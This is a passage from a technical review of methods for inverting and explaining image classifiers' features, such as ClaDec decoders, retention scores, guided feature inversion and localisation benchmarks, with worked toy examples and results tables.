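| Pictures and classifier | Layer | Reconstruction error, classifier's features | Reconstruction error, reference | Accuracy, classifier's features | Accuracy, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG | Last | 0.240 | 0.038 | 90.5% | 91.7% |
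| | Second from last | 0.109 | 0.017 | 91.8% | 92.1% |
| | Fifth from last | 0.038 | 0.002 | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG | Last | 0.16 | 0.12 | 31% | 37% |
| | Second from last | 0.11 | 0.06 | 41% | 37% |
| | Fifth from last | 0.08 | 0.01 | 49% | 43% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Last | 0.185 | 0.071 | 38.9% | 50.8% |
| | Second from last | 0.057 | 0.002 | 60.2% | 53.2% |
| | Fifth from last | 0.003 | 0.005 | 60.4% | 60.5% |

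For ResNet's second-from-last layer on CIFAR-100, the reconstructions from the classifier's features had nearly thirty times the error of the reference reconstructions, yet the new classifier was seven percentage points more accurate on them. Its accuracy of about 60% was also about the same as on the nearly perfect reconstructions from the fifth-from-last layer. The classifier's features seem to have kept most of the content that distinguishes the classes, while the reference reconstructions lost some of it despite their small pixel error. But a positive ΔAcc does not show where in the picture this content lies. The higher accuracy may also arise partly because the original classifier's training on labels had already made the classes easier to tell apart.

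The test usually fails at the last layer. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 31% against 37% with VGG, and 38.9% against 50.8% with ResNet. Schneider and Vlachos point out that this layer has few numbers and that its reconstructions are blurry or resemble a typical member of the class.

Despite this failure, the layer does contain information about the label. Its largest logit gives the classifier's own label, which was correct for more than 45% of CIFAR-100 pictures. With VGG, the new classifier was therefore at least 14 percentage points less accurate than the original one. Either the decoder did not draw the relevant content or the new classifier could not use it.

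In one case, the reference had a larger reconstruction error than the classifier (0.005 against 0.003). This could not happen with perfect training, because the reference could have ended up with the same weights as the classifier. Small differences from the reference may therefore be due to imperfect training.

An extended version of ClaDec also rewards the decoder for pictures that the original classifier labels correctly. For a picture X with label Y and reconstruction X̂, the decoder's loss is

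(1 − α) · Σᵢ (Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ)² + α · ℓ(C(X̂), Y),

where C is the original classifier, ℓ is its classification loss and α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0, only resemblance to the original counts, and at α = 1, only the label does. The earlier Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, attach α to the other term, so values of α from the two papers have opposite meanings.

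With VGG, raising α from 0 to 0.9 increased the reconstruction error from 7.49 to 8.35 (on a different scale from the table) and the new classifier's accuracy from 88.2% to 90.1%. At α = 1, the error was 285.5 and people could no longer recognise the pictures, but accuracy was still 90.3%. Handbag handles also became more uniform as α increased. α = 0 is the safest choice for finding retained regions, because any higher value rewards the decoder for drawing what the classifier responds to, whether or not the original contained it.

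### How a decoder can predict the background from the object

Schneider and Vlachos motivate the reference autoencoder with a picture with only two coordinates. A similar example shows how a decoder can reconstruct a region that the classifier ignores. Let x₁ describe the background, with mean 0 and variance 4, and x₂ the object, with mean 0 and variance 1. Classification depends only on the object, so the classifier computes a single feature, y = x₂.

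Suppose first that the background and the object are independent. The best decoder recovers the object exactly and outputs the average background, which is zero. Its squared error is 0 for the object and 4 for the background. A reference autoencoder that can store only one number would store the background, x₁, because it varies more, so its error would be 0 for the background and 1 for the object. The comparison correctly shows that the classifier dropped the background.

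Now suppose that the two have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because photographers usually find this bird among the same kind of leaves. Their covariance is 0.8 × 2 × 1 = 1.6, and the best linear decoder predicts the background as

x̂₁ = [Cov(x₁, x₂) / Var(x₂)] · y = 1.6y.

The background error falls to 4 − 1.6² = 1.44, so the decoder explains 64% of the background's variance. The classifier has not changed and still computes its feature from the object alone. The reference now has a background error of about 0.05, so the gap between the two errors shrinks from 4 to about 1.4.

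Measuring mutual information would not solve the problem. If the two variables follow a joint normal distribution, the feature contains −½ log₂(1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.74 bits of information about the background, even though repainting the background would not change the feature.

Swapping backgrounds at random among the test pictures exposes the decoder's guess. The background and object are then independent, but the decoder still predicts 1.6y, and its error is

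E[(x₁ − 1.6x₂)²] = 4 + 1.6² = 6.56.

This is worse than always guessing the average background, which would give an error of 4. If the feature had contained the background itself, the decoder could have learned to copy it, and the error would have stayed low. With real photographs, swapping backgrounds may also produce unusual features. Allakhverdov and colleagues warn that a trained decoder may work poorly on features that were rare in its training data, so some of the increase in error could come from the unnatural pictures.

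### Drawing many pictures from the same features

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, use a generative decoder to show the range of pictures that an encoder's features allow. Their method, representation-conditioned diffusion, trains a diffusion model that takes the features as an additional input (for ResNet-50, the pooled features). Training requires no labels, but each encoder needs its own diffusion model. One keeps the features fixed and generates several pictures from different random noise to see the range.

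Bordes and colleagues interpret whatever all the samples share as encoded in the features, and whatever varies as lost. But as with repeated searches, shared content may also come from the prior. In the two-variable example with correlated variables, an ideal sampler would draw backgrounds with a mean of 1.6y and a variance of 1.44 instead of 4. The backgrounds would be similar even though the classifier does not use the background, and almost identical if the correlation were close to 1. Variation is better evidence of loss than shared content is of encoding, provided that the diffusion model makes full use of the features.

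The study compared a supervised ResNet-50 with self-supervised ones, which are trained without labels. Self-supervised training typically teaches an encoder to give similar features to altered versions of the same photograph, such as crops or recoloured copies. During training, a small network called a projector processes the features further, and researchers usually discard it afterwards.

Samples from the self-supervised encoders' features varied little and kept even an animal's pose and size. They also reflected the background's colours and whether the photograph was in greyscale, even though the training had encouraged the encoders to ignore changes in colour. Samples from the projectors' outputs varied much more. Samples from the supervised ResNet-50 were in between, preserving object size and the general colour scheme but not the details of the background or the object's style.

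This comparison is now mainly of historical interest. It concerns ResNet-50 models from 2021 or earlier, and mostly their pooled features. Neukirch and colleagues later obtained closer matches from the full feature grids of ConvNeXt and SwinV2, which suggests that these losses are not typical of supervised classifiers.

### An untrained encoder

Another control replaces the trained classifier with a network of the same design whose weights are random, and trains a new decoder for it. Schneider and Vlachos ran this control, then repeated the experiment after 1, 4, 16 and 64 passes of classifier training. The reconstruction error was lowest before any classifier training, at 5.45. It rose to 6.61 after 4 passes and fell to 6.08 after 64. Reference autoencoders had an error of about 3.3 throughout.

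A random network can preserve so much information because random weighted sums tend to keep different pictures apart (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). Training for classification apparently destroys some of this information. But new classifiers trained on the reconstructions improved from 85.0% accuracy with the untrained encoder to 89.5% after 64 passes, so the information that remained became more useful for the task.

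If a region can be reconstructed equally well from an untrained network, a good reconstruction from the trained classifier is no evidence that the classifier learned to retain that region. If the reconstruction is worse after training, training has probably discarded some information about the region or made it harder to decode. Comparison with an untrained network does not show whether a decoder generated the region from its prior, because each decoder learns its own prior from the training pictures.

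### Shuffled features

Research on reconstructing what people see from their brain activity provides a more direct test for invented content. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined a method that translates brain scans into features and then uses a diffusion model to turn those into pictures. They shuffled the values at each point of the scans among the test pictures, which should have removed all information about what the person saw. They then generated five pictures for each target and selected the one most similar to it, as an earlier study had done with real scans. The selected pictures were still convincing. Anyone who draws several samples from a classifier's features should therefore choose which ones to show before comparing them with the photograph.

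With a classifier, the simplest version of this test gives the decoder the features of a different photograph. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, propose a measure of this kind for brain decoding. Adapted to a classifier, with decoder f, photograph x, its features φ, the features φ′ of another photograph and a similarity score s, it is

Λ = E[s(f(φ), x)] − E[s(f(φ′), x)].

Both terms should use the same random noise. If Λ is near zero for the wing region, the photograph's own features did not make the drawn wing more accurate, however good it looks. Zhang, Liang and Zhou present Λ as a diagnostic that still needs validation on independent data.

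The test is stricter when the other photograph shows another grosbeak, because features from a school bus would make nearly any bird reconstruction look good by comparison. The same problem affects tests of whether a reconstruction resembles its own photograph more than a randomly chosen one. Suppose the photographs fall into 10 equally large categories and the decoder recovers only the category. The reconstruction always resembles its own photograph more than one from another category, and does so half the time when the other photograph is from the same category, so the decoder's accuracy is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%.

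Zhang, Liang and Zhou point out that even a positive Λ within one species does not confirm every detail in the picture. It also does not distinguish copying from inference. In the two-variable example, shuffling the features raises the background error from 1.44 to 6.56, so the decoder passes the test even though the feature depends only on the object. To detect the inference, one has to change the background itself and recompute the features.

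### Encoding the reconstruction again

One can also pass the reconstruction back through the classifier and compare the new features with the original ones. A poor match shows that the decoder did not produce a picture compatible with the features. Neukirch and colleagues found a median cosine similarity of 0.40 for ResNet-50, 0.61 for ConvNeXt and 0.57 for SwinV2. Missing details in their ResNet-50 reconstructions may therefore be due partly to the decoder.

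Bordes and colleagues instead searched 50,000 validation photographs for those whose features were closest to the reconstruction's. The original photograph had an average rank of 1.00 for Dino, one of the self-supervised encoders, and 5.65 for the supervised ResNet-50. Bordes and colleagues suggest that supervised training gives photographs of the same class similar features, so a small deviation in the reconstruction's features is enough to bring another photograph closer. The supervised result therefore does not necessarily mean that the decoder was worse.

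Comparing predicted labels is an even less demanding test. The labels matched for 63% of the ResNet-50 reconstructions by Neukirch and colleagues. They also generated pictures from text prompts that contained only the name of a class and a broader category. ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to 68% of these, although they contained nothing from any particular photograph. The two figures measure slightly different things, but a matching label is clearly weak evidence that the details are right.

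Agreement between classifiers also rules out the explanation that the decoder exploits quirks of the classifier it inverts. ConvNeXt's labels for reconstructions made from ResNet-50's features matched those for the original images in 60% of cases, and SwinV2's did in 65%, about as often as ResNet-50's own labels.

A good match between the features of the reconstruction and the original does not rule out invented content either. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) describes a decoder that reconstructs handwritten digits from low-resolution versions. It was trained without the digits 1, 3 and 4, and drew clearly wrong digits in their place. Some of these reconstructions were still consistent with the inputs when reduced to low resolution again. In the two-variable example, a picture with the correct object matches whatever its background, because the classifier's feature does not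 depend on the background. A match is even less informative for methods that search for matching features, because they optimise the match directly.

### A second decoder

A second decoder for the same features can show that a poor reconstruction came from the first decoder's limits. Bordes and colleagues tried to reconstruct segmentation masks, flat coloured maps that mark the objects in street scenes, from the features of Dino, an encoder trained only on ImageNet. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs largely failed. Another, trained on such masks, reproduced them almost exactly, so the features did contain the information needed to draw them.

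Using decoders with different priors helps show which details come from the decoder. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), which studies brain recordings made with electrodes on the scalp, searches for pictures that match given features under increasingly strong image priors, including the Deep Image Prior and a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Details that appear only with the stronger prior probably come from it, while those that appear with both are more credible, unless the two decoders have learned the same associations.

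Changing the training photographs is another way to change the prior. To check the grosbeak's wing, one could train a second decoder on photographs in which the patch is randomly coloured. If that decoder still draws the correct colour for new birds, the colour must come from the features, because the decoder can no longer infer it from the rest of the bird. Leaving grosbeaks out of the training photographs is simpler, but the result is harder to interpret. Shirakawa and colleagues removed all pictures on a theme, such as skiing, from the data they used to train the translation from brain activity to features, and the predicted features often moved towards other themes. A decoder trained without grosbeaks may similarly draw a bird more like those in its training photographs, even if the features describe the wing correctly.

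Even if two decoders both fail to draw the patch, the classifier may still have kept it, because the decoders may share a weakness. The features also separated the two songbird species better than the reconstructions did.

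## Measuring how much of each region is retained

With a decoder and a reference autoencoder, one can compare regions within a photograph. The regions with the smallest difference between the original and the reconstruction are not necessarily the ones the classifier kept, because the difference depends on how much a region varies as well as on what the features contain.

A decoder that has learned what skies usually look like will get nearly every pixel of a plain blue sky right, even if the features contain nothing about that particular sky. A streaked wing has much more detail to reconstruct, so the error there may be larger even when the features determine most of the pattern.

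Schneider and Vlachos point out that a reconstruction can turn both a dark area and a nearly white one grey. A difference map then shows the first area as too bright and the second as too dark, but these changes in shade do not mean that either area is more important to the classifier than the other.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, considered the relative difference (x − x*) / x, where x is a pixel's value in the photograph and x* is its value in the reconstruction. They rejected it as too noisy, since neighbouring pixels with similar colour and texture could get very different scores. Dividing by the pixel value probably adds to the noise in dark areas, because an error of 0.02 is 100% of a pixel value of 0.02 but 2.5% of a pixel value of 0.80.

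### A retention score

A better measure is how far the decoder improves on a guess. For a given kind of region, let E be the decoder's mean squared error on the classifier's features, E_ref the error of the reference autoencoder, and E_avg the error of always predicting the average. The retention score is then

retention = (1 − E / E_avg) / (1 − E_ref / E_avg).

The score is an illustration built from standard parts, not an established metric. The numerator is the share of the region's variance that the decoder explains. The denominator is the same share for the reference autoencoder, which allows for the decoder's own limits. The error values in the following example are invented.

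| Region | E | E_ref | E_avg | Share explained, classifier's features | Share explained, reference | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Background | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.29 |
| Plain sky | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The sky has by far the smallest raw error, a fifth of the object's. But always predicting the average sky would do almost as well, so the decoder explains only 20% of the sky's variance. The object has the highest retention, and the sky's retention is close to that of the rest of the background.

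The result depends on which average one uses. For the sky, it should be the average over sky pixels in the training photographs, because with the average over all pixels, a decoder could score well just by recognising that the region is sky and painting it blue. One also needs many photographs that the decoder did not train on, because the variance of a single region in one photograph does not show how predictable such regions are.

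The ratio becomes unstable when the reference explains almost nothing. If the shares are 0.02 and 0.03, as they might be for fine texture, the retention of 0.67 is meaningless, and the report should say instead that the decoder can't measure this region. Small details need separate measurements. A chestnut patch that covers 3% of a bird hardly affects the average error over the bird, so retention for the whole bird could be 0.89 even if the patch is completely lost.

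The score also assumes that the decoder is trained to minimize squared error. A generative decoder that samples perfectly from the pictures compatible with the features has twice the squared error of one that outputs their average, because the sample and the original each deviate from the average independently. A share of 0.25 would fall to 1 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.5 for the same features.

Even a well-measured retention score does not show whether a region was copied from the features or inferred from other regions. In the earlier example with two correlated variables, the background's retention would be 0.64 / 0.99, or about 0.65, even though the classifier ignores the background. As before, telling the two cases apart requires altering the region and recomputing the features.

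### Covering a region and reconstructing again

Schneider and Vlachos did this in a comparison between ClaDec and Grad-CAM. They covered part of a picture with a grey square, passed the result through the classifier and decoded the new features. If X̂ is the reconstruction of the original picture and X̂ᵒᶜᶜ that of the covered one, the relevance of the covered pixels O is

R(O) = Σᵢ∈O ‖X̂ᵢᵒᶜᶜ − X̂ᵢ‖².

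Each picture was 32 × 32 pixels, and the 12 × 12 square took 16 different positions. For Grad-CAM, the relevance of a position was the sum of the heat map's values inside the square. Schneider and Vlachos then measured the classifier's accuracy with the most relevant square covered and with the least relevant one covered. A good method should produce a large gap between the two accuracies, while choosing squares at random would give a gap of zero.

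The table gives the gaps in percentage points, with ClaDec first and Grad-CAM second.

| Pictures and classifier | Last layer | Third from last | Fifth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG | 12.2 / 0.0 | 8.8 / 2.3 | 4.2 / 5.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG | 12.4 / 0.0 | 13.5 / 0.4 | 6.4 / 3.6 |
| MNIST, VGG | 22.1 / 0.0 | 23.4 / 0.0 | 22.7 / 8.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 14.3 / 15.2 | 0.4 / 10.5 | −1.3 / 1.5 |
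| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 10.0 / 3.7 | 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.6 / 0.1 |
| MNIST, ResNet | 32.9 / 2.3 | 25.1 / 28.6 | 26.4 / 0.1 |

ClaDec had the larger gap in eight of nine comparisons with VGG but only four of nine with ResNet. Grad-CAM's gaps are zero in VGG's last layer because that layer has no grid, which makes the heat map uniform. Even the third layer from the end has only 2 × 2 positions. Comparing each method at its best layer is fairer. On CIFAR-100, the best gaps with VGG are 12.2 points for ClaDec and 5.0 for Grad-CAM, and with ResNet they are 14.3 for ClaDec and 15.2 for Grad-CAM.

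ClaDec's weak results in ResNet's earlier layers come from using raw pixel differences. An early layer preserves nearly everything, including the grey square, so the reconstruction changes only where the square is, and it changes most where the original was very bright. In one picture of a mouse and one of a woman, the most relevant area according to R was plain white background, and the least relevant area contained part of the mouse or the woman. Dividing R by the change in the input pixels could correct this, but that would need testing.

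The experiment measures more than retention, since a fall in accuracy shows that covering the region affected the label. But a grey square also adds a shape to the image. Schneider and Vlachos suspect that, on MNIST, ResNet may sometimes have treated a square on the empty background as a 0 or part of an 8.

### Guided feature inversion

ClaDec's occlusion experiment tries a fixed set of squares, while guided feature inversion, a method by Du and colleagues, searches for the region itself. It is the main method that uses feature inversion to map regions directly.

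The method starts from the search for a matching image, but restricts which images the search can produce. Let x₀ be the photograph, p a blurred copy of it and m a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The candidate image is a blend of the two,

b(m) = m ⊙ x₀ + (1 − m) ⊙ p,

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1 the original remains, and where it is 0 only the blurred copy does. Du and colleagues also considered a uniform grey picture and random noise for p. With Φ as the classifier up to the chosen layer, the search minimises

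‖Φ(b(m)) − Φ(x₀)‖² + α · (average of m).

The first term would be zero if the mask kept the whole photograph. The second term penalises large masks, so the search is for a small part of the photograph that still reproduces the features. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

A free choice of mask has 50,176 values for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, such masks could break up into scattered specks that exploited quirks of the network. They therefore built the mask from the network's own channels, which often respond to recognisable parts such as faces. If Aᵢ is the map of channel i for this photograph, then

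m = Σᵢ ωᵢ Aᵢ, with every ωᵢ ≥ 0.

The method rescales this sum to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the photograph. For VGG-19, a 19-layer network, only 512 weights ωᵢ remain to be found. The penalty on the mask's area becomes a penalty on the weights, and the first objective is now

‖Φ(b(m)) − Φ(x₀)‖² + γ Σᵢ ωᵢ.

This version no longer strictly minimizes the size of the mask, because halving all the weights lowers the penalty but leaves the rescaled mask unchanged. The mask's size therefore also depends on the available channels and the length of the search, which was only 10 steps in the experiments.

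The resulting mask covers all the objects whose details matter to the features, whatever their class. A second stage refines it for one class c. Let P_c be the probability that the classifier assigns to that class. Starting from the weights of the first stage, another 70 steps minimise

−P_c(b(m)) + λ P_c(b(1 − m)) + δ Σᵢ ωᵢ.

The first term rewards a mask whose contents are enough for the classifier to recognise the class. The second penalises it if the classifier can still recognise the class from what lies outside the mask. The constants λ and δ were both 1 in most experiments. The two stages together took about 8 seconds per photograph for VGG-19.

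One photograph showed an elephant and a zebra. VGG-19 gave "African elephant" a probability of 95.3% and "zebra" 0.2%. The mask from the first stage covered both animals. The second stage produced one mask for the elephant, emphasising its head, ears and trunk, and another for the zebra, emphasising its striped body. The classifier's features clearly retained the zebra, although it had almost no part in the prediction.

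The first-stage mask can, however, omit regions that the features retain, because it leaves out any region where blurring hardly changes the features. Blurring a plain sky barely changes it, so the mask can leave the sky out even if the features record its exact colour. The second stage depends on the class probability, so it estimates which regions the classifier uses, at least when the alternative is a blurred version of them.

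### Localisation error and the pointing game

Du and colleagues tested their masks against boxes that people had drawn around the objects in ImageNet photographs. They kept the part of each mask above a threshold, which they chose using 1,000 training photographs, and drew the tightest rectangle around it. The rectangle counted as correct if its overlap with the human-drawn box, divided by the area the two covered together, exceeded 0.5.

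Guided feature inversion had a localisation error of 38.2%, compared with 41.7% for a map of the class score's gradient with respect to each pixel. The best method in the comparison had an error of 36.9%. It comes from *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) and trains a separate network to produce masks. Du and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from an earlier paper.

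Such small differences don't mean much, because the choice of layer affected the error much more. When Du and colleagues built the mask from other layers of VGG-19, the error rose to between 43.7% and 54.0%. With no threshold, it was 50.1%. They took this last result as a sign that the method suppresses the background well, but without a threshold the rectangle probably covers most of the photograph, and objects in ImageNet often fill much of the frame.

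In the pointing game, a simpler test, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside a box around an object of the right class. On 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection with 20 classes and often several objects per picture, guided feature inversion scored 54.7% and Grad-CAM 55.0%. The gradient map scored 53.1%, and always pointing at the centre of the picture scored 48.3%.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) found that much of the reported progress in locating objects with classifiers trained only on labels came from using human-drawn boxes to choose thresholds and other settings. They gave six methods the same number of boxes for tuning and scored each at its best threshold. The oldest, class activation mapping (CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM), located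 the object correctly in 63.5% of ImageNet photographs, averaged over three networks. The best of the five newer methods scored 0.3 percentage points higher. A baseline that always predicted a blob at the centre of the picture scored 52.5%.

The study did not include guided feature inversion, but it gives reason to doubt close rankings from that period. CAM's error was 48.1% in the comparison by Du and colleagues and 36.5% in this study. That difference is several times larger than the gap between guided feature inversion and the gradient map, though the protocol may not explain all of it because the networks also differed.

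Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, kept the idea of building a mask from weighted channels but dropped feature matching. Their method chooses the weights that maximise the class's logit for the masked picture. They also tested Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless map that keeps almost the whole picture. Its ranking depended on the measure. With ResNet-50, its localisation error was 54.0%, lower than Grad-CAM's 65.8% and Opti-CAM's 64.8%. On box accuracy, a related measure, it scored 47.9%, below Grad-CAM's 56.2%.

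In *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) train a small network to produce a mask of zeros and ones that preserves the class probabilities and the features at five layers of ResNet-18. The mask must also preserve the label when random content replaces everything outside it. In one photograph of an otter, about 2% of the pixels, mostly on the face and fur, were enough to preserve the label. The paper presents only examples, so it is unclear how often the method works this well.

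More recent pointing-game scores are much higher. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on PASCAL VOC 2012 of 89.0% for Grad-CAM and 94.7% for its own method, which lets each channel's weight vary across the picture and combines a coarse layer with a finer one. These scores can't be compared with those from 2018 because the classifiers and photographs differ. The objects also covered 44% of the picture on average, so a randomly chosen point would land on the object almost half the time.

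The method that did best in the pointing game ranked near the bottom on overlap with the boxes, scoring 26.1% against 37.8% for Grad-CAM. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues explain that diffuse maps cover large boxes better than concentrated maps do. Their method had the best overlap for objects that filled less than a tenth of the picture.

### Why object boxes are a poor yardstick

Both tests measure whether a map finds the object. This shows whether it finds what the classifier relies on only if classifiers always rely on the object alone. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note that people can mark where an object is but not the evidence a model uses, because that evidence is internal to the model. If a classifier recognised the grosbeak by the leaves around it, a correct map would highlight the leaves and fail the test, while a map that outlined the bird would pass.

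In a related result, Choe and colleagues prove that even if we know exactly how strongly each patch of a picture indicates a class, a threshold can separate the object from the background only if every part of the object indicates the class at least as strongly as every part of the background. For example, water might indicate the class "duck" with a probability of 0.6, and a duck's feet might indicate it with a probability of only 0.4 because they are usually hidden. Any threshold low enough to include the feet then also includes the water. Choe and colleagues see this as an obstacle to locating objects. It also means that an explanation can describe the evidence perfectly and still get a poor score.

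Classifiers make heavy use of an object's surroundings. Zhang, Torres and colleagues used the human-drawn boxes to mask images given to VGG-16. The classifier's confidence in its prediction fell by 67.2% on average when they kept only the contents of the box, and by 44.0% when they kept only what lay outside it. These masked images look unlike anything in the training data, and the hole left by the box may reveal the object's size and position, so the results don't show that the background matters more than the object. But even a perfect box is clearly a poor description of what this classifier needs. Zhang, Torres and colleagues conclude that localisation and interpretability are "not necessarily aligned".

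A low score can be hard to interpret, as one study of medical images illustrates. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues applied their method to a brain tumour classifier and measured how strongly the maps concentrated on the tumour relative to its area. For meningiomas, which have sharp edges, the concentration was 4.2 times what chance would give. For gliomas, which grow into the surrounding tissue, it was only 1.7 times, although the tumours were similar in size. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may recognise gliomas partly by swelling and displaced tissue outside the marked area. If so, the glioma maps are correct and concentration on the marked area is the wrong way to judge them, but the study does not test this.

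A low score can also result from a coarse grid. Pituitary tumours covered, on average, less than one cell of the classifier's last 8 × 8 grid, and Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the tumour in only 1.3% of cases. Adding a 30 × 30 layer raised the new method's score from 7.3% to 27.7% without changing the classifier.

Higher scores are no more conclusive. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of ResNet-50 to distinguish the same three kinds of tumour in 3,064 brain scans. They trained one normally and gave the other an additional objective, which encouraged the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped scan to match the original scan's map after the same flip or crop. Neither version saw the tumours' outlines during training.

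The additional objective raised the pointing-game score from 27.2% to 36.0%. Akter and colleagues then removed or restored parts of the scans in order of their scores on the map and recorded the effect on the prediction. Of the three tests, one favoured the new version, one favoured the ordinary version and one showed no difference. The experiment used a single random seed, so the small differences may not be reliable. Still, the new version was clearly better at finding the tumour without being consistently better at identifying what the predictions depended on.

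One possible reason is that a classifier can predict the type of tumour in this collection from parts of the scan outside the tumour, as shown in earlier work that Akter and colleagues cite. Both versions classified more than 94% of the pituitary tumours correctly, even though the highest point of the map lay inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases. Akter and colleagues recommend reporting localisation and the classifier's reliance on a region separately.

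Boxes remain useful for checking whether a map can locate an object. But for the grosbeak, a hit in the pointing game could land on the beak, tail or wing, so it would not show whether the map had highlighted the chestnut patch. Testing whether the classifier relies on a region requires changing that region and observing the prediction, and these tests also need checking. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that measures of how well a map captures the pixels' true relevance can be statistically unreliable and inconsistent, so a ranking of methods based on them may not be trustworthy.

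## Testing whether the retained regions drive the prediction

A classifier can retain the background of a photograph in its features and still ignore it, because the output layer can combine the features so that the background cancels. Suppose a picture consists of only two numbers, b for the background and o for the object, and the output layer receives two channels:

h₁ = b + o,  h₂ = b − o.

Both channels contain the background b, and a decoder can recover it exactly by averaging them. If the logit of class A is ½h₁ − ½h₂, the background cancels and the logit equals o. For example, when o = 1, the channels are 4 and 2 for b = 3, and 8 and 6 for b = 7, but the logit is 1 in both cases.

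The logit of another class can depend on the background through the same channels. Let the logit of class B be ¾h₁ − ¼h₂ − 2, which equals ½b + o − 2. With o = 1, this logit is 0.5 when b = 3 and 2.5 when b = 7, so the classifier chooses A in the first case and B in the second. The background changes the label without affecting A's logit. A test of use should therefore also measure the margin, which is the difference between the logits of two classes. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) uses a similar two-channel model.

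Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define the difference formally. Features encode a quantity M if they share mutual information with it. A family of decoders can decode M if one of them recovers it within a chosen tolerance. A classifier f with input O uses M if

P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f(O) | do(M = m₂)) for some m₁ ≠ m₂,

where "do" means that someone sets M to a value and leaves the rest alone. Comparing photographs that happen to have different backgrounds is not enough. If grosbeaks usually sit among the same leaves, the predicted label will correlate with the leaves even in a classifier that looks only at the bird.

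Su and Zhang prove that a quantity can be decodable from a classifier's features without affecting its prediction. In their example, the features are M and an unrelated quantity Z, and the prediction is the sign of Z. They also prove that features can encode a quantity that no decoder recovers well. If M is equally likely to be positive or negative and the features contain only M², every decoder has to guess the sign of M. So a classifier may still use a region that is missing from the reconstruction.

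Probing, which means training small classifiers on a network's features, has long had the same problem. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls it well established that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the network uses it. Networks can retain information they don't need. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained AlexNets to name either the shape, the texture or the colour in artificial pictures. The two properties that a network didn't have to name were harder to decode from it than from an untrained network, but decoding them still worked better than chance.

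### Drawing one channel at a time

To see how a real output layer combines the background in different channels, one needs a picture of what each channel contributes. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, introduced a method for this. It relies on vector-Jacobian products, like Shu's later source-grounded inversion, but corrects them more simply:

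1. Run the photograph through the classifier. At the last grid, keep the values of one channel i and set all other channels to zero.
2. Send these values backwards through one stage of the network by multiplying them by the transposed Jacobian (the "adjoint").
3. Apply a Local Adjoint Corrector (LAC). For each map v in the backward signal, it computes γ · (v − mean of v) / (standard deviation of v) + β, where γ and β are trained constants.
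4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier stage until the signal reaches the pixels. The result is the channel's picture Vᵢ.

The correctors compensate for two defects of the raw products. Signals can grow or shrink out of proportion as they pass back through the network, and layers that shrink the grid leave periodic patterns. A corrector only changes the contrast and brightness of a whole map, so it can't create shapes, which all come from the network's derivatives.

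Shu left the classifier unchanged and trained the constants for 10,000 steps to make the channel pictures, weighted by each channel's activity, add up to the photograph. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the sum's structural similarity to the photograph (1 for identical pictures) was 0.417, compared with 0.159 for a decoder of the kind Dosovitskiy and Brox trained.

The same channel pictures can also be combined for a single class. If wᵢ is the weight of channel i in the logit of class c, the class picture is

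X_c = Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢ.

It splits exactly into a part from the channels with positive weights and a part from those with negative weights. Shu measured how far each of these pictures concentrates on the object with the foreground energy,

FG = (sum of squared pixel values inside the object's outline) / (sum of squared pixel values in the whole picture).

A picture with the same energy everywhere would have a foreground energy equal to the object's share of the area.

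### The scene in the parts, the object in the sum

Shu applied this to two collections of photographs with outlined objects, CUB-200 (200 bird species) and Oxford-IIIT Pet (37 breeds of cats and dogs). The classifiers were ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Base, each trained on ImageNet and given a new output layer for the birds or pets.

For all four networks, the positive and negative parts each showed the whole scene, while their sum concentrated on the animal. For ConvNeXt-Base on CUB-200, the foreground energy was 42.5% in each part and 72.2% in the sum. The animals covered roughly 40% to 55% of the pictures, so neither part concentrated on the bird. Shu attributes the difference to destructive interference, since the parts contain the same background with opposite signs and it cancels when they are added, as in the two-channel example.

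Higher foreground energy does not by itself prove that the background cancelled. Shu's later study gives a counterexample with three pixels, where only the first belongs to the object. The pictures (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) each have half their energy in the object. Their sum, (2, 1, 1), has two thirds there, although nothing has cancelled. But adding two pictures can at most double their combined energy in the object. This reinforcement could raise a share of 42.5% to about 60%, so the reported 72.2% implies that some of the background did cancel in the pictures.

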